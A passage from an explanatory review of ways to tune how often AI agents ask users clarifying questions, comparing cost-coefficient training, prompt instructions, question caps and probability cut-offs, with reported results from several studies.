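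A developer could instead train the model to take a cost coefficient as an input, which the operator can then adjust. SGP, a 2025 method by Berant and colleagues, works this way, and CIGAsk's paper compares the two methods. SGP's reported answer score on PACIFIC was 0.726, while CIGAsk scored 0.774 with the same base model, Gemma-2-9B. The tests differed, so the gap doesn't show that steering made SGP worse. Moon's experiments are a reason for caution, because a model trained on two thresholds responded in the wrong order when given a new one.

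Instructions can also make agents ask more or less, but their effect is hard to predict. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told newer coding agents that they must ask or fail the task, and that they must not infer missing details from the code. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, then solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%, and asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Code solved only 12% with the same instructions, and no version got it above 15%. The instructions therefore had to be worded differently for each agent.

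Another option is to cap the number of questions. Deng and colleagues tried this while forcing their clarifier to ask more of the questions it was allowed. Average success rose from about 15% without questions to over 21% at a moderate cap, then levelled off or fell at higher caps, so the cap needed tuning too. They conclude that the agent or a separate controller still has to decide whether a question is worth the burden on the user.

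With an open model such as CLAIM's, an operator could also read the probability that the model assigns to asking and apply a cut-off to it. The operator could then adjust how often the model asks without retraining it, but would again need labelled requests to choose the cut-off.
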